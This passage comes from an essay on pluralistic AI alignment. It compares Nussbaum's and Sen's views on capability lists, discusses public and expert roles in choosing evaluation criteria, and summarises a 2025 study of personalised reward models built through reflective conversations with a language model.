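Nussbaum defends a list of ten capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation and play. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argues that a theory of justice has to say which freedoms matter, because some are trivial and others, such as the freedom to pollute, are harmful. Asking people what they want isn't enough, since those who have always lacked something may have learned not to want it. The list is general enough for each country to work out the details, and Nussbaum accepts that it may need revision. She also requires a minimum level of each capability, and having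 more of one can't make up for lacking another, as it could in a plain weighted sum.

Sen replied in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004). He objects to a single permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion, but accepts lists made for particular purposes. He helped develop the United Nations' Human Development Index, which uses a very short one. The right list depends on its purpose and on circumstances. In 1947, for example, India could reasonably concentrate on basic education and health, but access to the internet has since become important. Sen argues that people also come to understand the value of different capabilities through public discussion, so the weights should be open to debate too.

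The 2023 exercise offers some support for each of them. The public asked for accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list didn't specifically mention. This is the kind of contribution Sen expects from public discussion. But the Americans who took part left out the protections for non-Western audiences, who had no vote. An expert list can protect people absent from the discussion, as long as the experts think of them.

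Attributes learned from people's choices do less well by either standard. The choices come without public reasons, and they can only reveal preferences about differences among the available responses. People who have only received secular replies about grief may also not think to want anything else, which is Nussbaum's concern about relying on what people say they want. Learned attributes are more useful for checking whether a written list is missing something.

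The best arrangement is probably for experts to propose a short list of minimum standards and publish their reasons, while the public adds, removes and groups the adjustable attributes and can challenge the minimums. An adjustable attribute shouldn't need majority support if a substantial minority cares about it. The list has to stay limited, though, because every attribute needs reliable scores and users have to understand what they are weighting.

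### Letting each person define their own criteria

Another option is to have no shared list, which Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their main study, 21 university participants judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. Each person commented on a few examples. The language model GPT-3.5 then listed criteria the person might be using and others to consider. After the person replied and commented on one more example, the whole conversation became the prompt for a model that evaluated new examples on that person's behalf.

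The participants used 12 different criteria between them, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard or collected rubbish before apples. One person used a single criterion and three used seven. Only one pair used the same set. On average, two people shared about 36% of the criteria that either of them used. Most people combined their criteria through priorities and conditions, which a weighted sum can't fully represent.

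In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The table shows how often each method matched a person's judgments. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation, 4 or 6 examples | 68% | 65% |
| Comments on examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person, 30 examples | 59% | 79% |
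| One network for everyone, 30 examples per person | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies. In the study of respect, the shared network did no better than guessing, even with data from 21 people. Participants in the driving study agreed more and used more similar criteria, and there the shared network did much better than the reflective conversations. Both studies were small and used an old language model, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two tasks. Conversations seem most useful when people define a value differently and have time to give only a few examples. The conversations took about 16 minutes per person in the first study and 18 in the second.

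Even with this method, the language model has some influence over how people define their criteria. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the model's suggestions, although that may be a benefit of reflection.

The main drawback is that people's judgments are no longer comparable. If one person's "respect" means staying in an orchard and another's means sharing apples, averaging their weights on respect is meaningless. The system also produces only a yes or a no, so it can't show how much more respectful one action is than another. Blair and colleagues leave combining these personal models to future work and suggest social choice theory as a starting point. The models could vote on whole responses, as in Freedman's jury, since this requires no shared criteria.
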